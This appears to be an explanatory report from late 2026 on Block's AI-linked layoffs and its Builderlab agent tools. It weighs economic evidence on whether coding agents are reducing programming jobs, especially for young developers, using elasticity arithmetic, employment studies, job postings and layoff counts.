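The terms were somewhat less generous than in February. Employees in the United States can get at least seven weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, down from 20 weeks plus a week per year. Those who sign an agreement also receive 90 days' pay without having to work, which brings the total close to the earlier one. The $5,000 payment is the same, but health cover lasts three months instead of six. These terms matter to people who can't find work quickly. Sneh Hira, who lost her job in February, compared looking for a new one to dating, with promising interviews followed by silence, according to Tech Times UK's *Laid-Off Block Worker Compares Job Hunt to Dating Apps* (2026).

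The November cuts may be closer to what people imagine when they hear that AI has replaced a job. Block had mainly dismissed people who build products in February, but in November it named routine tasks that tools now handled and cut the jobs of people who did such tasks. Those tools were probably AI, which would mean the technology had begun to affect areas where less of the work is programming.

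Cutting risk operations is also a different kind of gamble. At a payments company, these teams typically investigate suspicious accounts and transactions that software has flagged. Block was cutting these jobs in the same week that its proposed settlement over money-laundering controls was reported. Better tools may well catch more suspicious payments than tired reviewers do. If they don't, Block could face another settlement years later, as happened with the present ones.

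### Builderlab

Block now sells the tools that it says allowed it to shrink. In the autumn it introduced Builderlab, a set of products based on Buzz, its workspace for staff and AI agents. Faye (2026), in *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*, described a business model common in open-source software, in which the code is free and customers can pay Block to host the system. Block said little at the launch about prices or expected sales.

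Dorsey told the audience in San Francisco that Block had built the tools for its own needs and was opening them up because the opportunity was much bigger than Block. Owen Jennings, by then chief operating officer, expected the company to earn its first revenue directly from AI tools in the fourth quarter. Any such revenue will be tiny at first compared with Block's quarterly gross profit of more than $3 billion, almost all of which comes from payments, lending and its other existing businesses.

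Builderlab gives Block a commercial reason to promote its own story, because businesses deciding whether to let agents work alongside their staff will want an example of a large company that has done it. Dorsey later said he made the layoffs because the chain of command held up information, which is also the problem Builderlab is meant to solve.

A commercial motive doesn't make the story false, and it can't explain much about the original decision, because Block announced the layoffs about five months before it released Buzz and had no paid product that depended on them at the time. The motive matters more for what Block has said since the summer, particularly its unaudited figures on output per engineer. Block chooses which figures to publish and when, and it now has reason to impress customers as well as shareholders.

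## Whether programming jobs are disappearing beyond Block

Block may need far fewer programmers even if the world needs more. The people it dismissed can work elsewhere, and cheaper programming may lead other companies to start projects they could not afford. In the United States, employment of software developers reached a record high in early 2026, but young people had a harder time getting hired in programming and other work that AI can do.

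### Why higher productivity can raise or lower employment

According to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), AI can replace people whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and so increase the demand for them. For programmers, which effect is stronger depends largely on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

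In the simplest case, programmers' pay is the only cost of making software, and companies pass all their savings on to customers. If each programmer produces A times as much as before, the price of software falls to 1/A of its old level, and customers buy A^e times as much. Making that much software takes A^e/A, or A^(e−1), times as many programmers as before.

Suppose agents make programmers 50% more productive, so A is 1.5 and the price falls by a third. If e is 0.5, customers buy 22% more software, and companies need 18% fewer programmers. If e is 1, customers buy 50% more and employment stays the same. If e is 1.5, they buy 84% more and employment rises 22%.

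| Productivity multiple, A | Jobs if e = 0.5 | Jobs if e = 1 | Jobs if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | −12% | no change | +14% |
| 1.5 | −18% | no change | +22% |
| 2 | −29% | no change | +41% |

In practice, software companies also pay for servers, sales staff and, increasingly, AI models. If programmers' pay is only half the cost and the other half stays the same, a 50% rise in productivity lowers the price by 17% instead of 33%. With e at 1.5, customers then buy 31% more software, and employment falls 12% instead of rising 22%. Jobs would grow only if e were above about 2.2.

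Companies may also keep what they save on programming as profit instead of lowering prices. Genre and Parpais report that the roughly 7,000 French firms the Banque de France surveyed in early 2026 did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly over the next three years. Few of those firms sell software, but many use it.

A lot of software has no price. Most software engineers work inside companies that sell something other than software, according to Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. For a bank or a supermarket chain, the effect of cheaper software depends on how many more projects become worth doing. The formula also assumes that only programmers make software. If accountants and product managers build their own with agents, output can grow without adding programming jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that this won't happen,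 noting that people also hoped FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL would let non-programmers write their own software.

Those who expect demand to grow have good historical arguments but no reliable estimate of e, the price elasticity of demand. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that American software output per developer grew 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, which he takes as a sign that demand is elastic. But he calculates productivity by dividing output by the number of developers, so output growing faster than productivity just means that employment grew. Demand for software also rises for reasons other than its price, such as higher incomes and the spread of smartphones.

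Bessen also warns that demand can stop growing. In the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a length of cloth, yet textile employment grew for decades because people bought so much more cloth. By the middle of the 20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts no longer increased demand much. Narayanan and Kapoor think software is nowhere near that point.

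Crane and Soto (2026) point out in *AI and Coder Employment* that demand probably responds more in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Jobs could therefore fall for a few years and then recover, which would do little to help people who graduate in the meantime.

### How many developers have jobs

The United States had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, according to Bessen, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some of this rise of about 19% may reflect changing job titles. DeLong points out in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the country had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, and that by 2025 it had only 250,000 but also had 2.25 million software developers.

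Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, avoid some of this problem by counting a wider group of about 5.8 million "coders", which includes programmers, web developers and database administrators. They used the government's monthly household survey. Employment in this group grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since.

Some of that slowdown happened because the industries that employ coders grew more slowly. To adjust for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had kept the same share of each industry's jobs. If banks, for example, increased their staff by 5% but their coders by only 2%, the 3-point gap would have to come from something specific to coders. By this method, growth in coding jobs has been about 3 percentage points a year lower since ChatGPT's release than before. Over three years, that amounts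 to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been.

Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated half a million jobs. Many of the people who would have taken those jobs found other work, and the result depends on which occupations count as coding. When they made that group about a quarter larger or smaller, around half of their estimates were no longer statistically significant. But most of their tests on jobs that AI barely affects showed no similar slowdown.

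The shortfall is also larger than the formula would predict from Bessen's productivity figures. If productivity had kept growing at its old rate of 3.9% a year, it would have been about 6% lower by 2025. Even if AI caused all of the extra growth and cheaper software attracted no new demand, companies would need only about 6% fewer developers, compared with Crane and Soto's shortfall of about 9%. The two calculations cover different groups of workers and only a few years, so the difference may not mean much. It could also mean that other things held back hiring, or, as Crane and Soto suggest, that companies stopped hiring because they expected AI to make programmers more productive later. That would resemble Block's decision, except that Block dismissed people instead of leaving jobs unfilled.

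### Job postings for developers

In June 2026, postings for software developers on the job site Indeed were 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs were about the same as before the pandemic. But Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research group, found that developer postings had risen by almost 15% since Anthropic released Claude Code in late February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen 7%.

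There is no sign that Block's announcement set off a collapse in hiring. FRED's index *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, where 100 is the level of February 2020, stood at 71.0 the day after the announcement, 72.1 on 1 May and about 72.5 in June.

Record employment and few vacancies can coexist. Companies advertise jobs when somebody leaves or when they want to grow, so a large workforce can produce few openings if developers stay where they are. Postings were also abnormally high in 2022, when they had more than doubled, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). No other field had as big a boom and bust. Postings also don't always represent real openings, since AI makes it easier for employers to write ones they don't seriously intend to fill.

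The recovery has mostly helped experienced developers. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and many of those were also senior roles.

### Young people in jobs that AI can do

The most detailed American evidence on age comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at its client firms. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

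Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. But employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

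These results cover many occupations, including customer service and bookkeeping, and the gap stays about the same when computer jobs are excluded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that employment of young software developers has also declined substantially. Digital Applied (2026), a business website, cites a Stanford figure for that decline of nearly 20% from the 2024 peak. The figure is second-hand, and measuring from a peak makes any fall look as large as possible. It also can't be compared with the 19%, which measures how far young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind other young people.

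Nationally, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers may be smaller than the ADP data indicate. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, where it could easily have been zero. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Many developers work in those industries, so the ADP figures are probably a better guide to their prospects than to those of young people in general.

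Studies from other countries differ. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, the Banque de France (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Young Canadians also had trouble getting jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests that a weak job market was at least partly to blame. Neither result is specific to developers.

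### Fewer hires, few extra dismissals

In the ADP data, young people's employment fell because companies slowed hiring, rather than because of more dismissals. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. But the hiring rate fell further in exposed jobs.

A study of résumés and job advertisements from 285,000 American firms had a similar result to the payroll data. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) counted a company as having adopted AI if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. Junior hiring at these companies slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing, according to AI World. However, companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in many other ways.

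Employers have good reasons to avoid layoffs. Severance is expensive, and the people who leave take their knowledge of the company's systems with them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company can get the same result in a few years by not replacing people who resign. If 10% of the staff leave each year and the company hires nobody, it will be 41% smaller after five years, the same reduction Block announced in a day.

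The typical company seems to have kept its experienced developers and hired fewer beginners, so Block is a poor guide to what has happened to programmers elsewhere. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs have been laid off at higher rates.

AI may harm beginners more than experienced developers because it is better at supplying the knowledge beginners bring to a job. A recent graduate mostly knows what is written in textbooks and manuals, which language models are trained on. An experienced developer also knows why the company's refund code works the way it does, which may not be written down anywhere. The ADP data fit this explanation. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly used it to help with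 their own work.

### Other explanations

Any comparison of programming jobs that starts in late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, may also pick up the effects of other changes that year. Interest rates began to rise in March, Americans spent less time and money online as the pandemic eased, and a change in tax law made it more expensive to employ developers.

Higher interest rates make it harder for start-ups and other growing companies to raise money. Google economists blamed them for the fall in young people's employment soon after the first version of the ADP study appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by allowing for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, and their estimate hardly changed. But their measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss much of the effect on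 software. The timing is more persuasive evidence against interest rates as the main cause, because the gap kept widening as rates levelled off and then fell.

The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains more, especially for vacancies. Developer postings fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, when language models could do far less programming than they can now, and have risen since Claude Code arrived. If coding agents had been the main cause of the fall, postings should have kept falling as the agents improved. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported in late 2025 that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributed the slowdown in technology hiring partly to overstaffing after the pandemic and partly to AI. Crane and Soto found that employment in industries with many coders was about where it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate, as if those industries had hired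 too early and then held back until the trend caught up.

The hiring boom and its reversal don't fully explain what happened to young people. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs rose 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost all of that gain by November 2022. If companies were only undoing the boom, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

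The tax change also took effect in 2022. Companies had been able to deduct the cost of developing software immediately, but now had to spread the deduction over several years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rules, but would have had one under the new rules. Studies disagree about whether companies cut their research spending as a result. The tax change is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because growth in coding jobs also slowed in industries that employ relatively few coders, where the change should have mattered less.

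Offshoring is harder to rule out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same gap among young people in jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller, which are also hard to send abroad. That is evidence against offshoring as the cause in exposed jobs generally, but it is weak evidence about developers, who can work from almost anywhere. More than 30% of American coders work for firms that design computer systems or develop software for other companies, and clients can often move these contracts abroad. AI might encourage this by helping foreign teams understand unfamiliar code, or discourage it by making American developers cheaper per unit of work.

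Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation, because graduates hold most of the exposed jobs and the pandemic disrupted their schooling. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers shrank from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms, it shrank to 6 points and could have been due to chance. But AI may harm graduates because it can supply the knowledge they gained at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

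AI is probably one cause of the decline in junior hiring, because the decline has lasted a long time and closely tracks the kind of work AI can do. The case that AI has reduced total developer employment is much weaker.

### Other companies' cuts and Dorsey's forecast

Dorsey predicted on 26 February 2026 that most companies would reach the same conclusion as Block within a year and make similar changes. Other companies have begun to cite AI more often when they cut jobs. American employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 layoffs announced between January and November 2026, by the count of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

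These cuts have come in bursts. *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total* (Moadel, 2026) reported that more than 87,000 were announced by the end of May. At most about 34,000 followed in the next five months, then almost 21,000 in November. The companies citing AI in November were no longer mainly in technology. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, pointed to consumer-product makers and insurers, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

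Layoff trackers give different totals because they count different things. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025, last updated October 2026) includes any cut for which a company or major news outlet named AI or automation as a cause. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) counts technology workers laid off for any reason. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives Challenger's total for the technology industry.

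| Source | What it counts | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 中财网, from Challenger | American job cuts attributed to AI | 142,393 by the end of November |
| Duarte | People affected by cuts linked to AI or automation | more than 170,000 by 2 October |
| Blumenfeld | All job cuts at American technology companies | 178,450 by the end of November |
| Gonzales | Technology workers affected by layoffs | about 196,000 by late October |

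None of these totals shows how many companies cut as deeply as Block, or how many of those laid off were programmers. They also depend on what employers choose to say. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was better received than financial trouble. Snap's chief executive cited AI when the company cut about 1,000 jobs in April, but an activist investor had been demanding lower costs. In May the press linked 3,000 job cuts at the software company Intuit to its new AI deals, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

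Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers in the reported layoffs. That is 0.2%, compared with 21% in Challenger's national count. The true share is probably somewhere in between, because companies can impress investors by mentioning AI in a press release but gain nothing by ticking the box and may face awkward questions if they do.

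Some companies that cut jobs because of AI did so based on what they expect it to do later. In a Harvard Business Review survey of over 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said they had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had already put to use. The 60% who had cut jobs in anticipation offer only limited support for Dorsey's forecast, because most of their cuts were not large and, since the survey was out by June, some probably came before he made it.

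Other companies have adopted agents without dismissing their engineers. The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its pull requests per developer and kept its engineering staff. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI-related layoffs at companies such as IBM and SAP as a way of moving jobs from older products to faster-growing ones. Across the economy, employers' announced hiring plans were up 36% on the year by November. Their announced job cuts were down 41%, mostly because the government had announced so many cuts in 2025.

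As a prediction about layoffs, Dorsey's forecast looks badly wrong with less than three months to go. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs outside farming. If the companies that provide half of those jobs had cut as deeply as Block, more than 30 million people would have lost their jobs. The cuts employers attributed to AI come to less than 0.1% of all jobs. The labour market did weaken in November. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

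Dorsey may be closer to right about companies needing fewer people for the same work. A company that reaches this conclusion can leave jobs unfilled for years without announcing it, and those jobs won't appear in layoff trackers.
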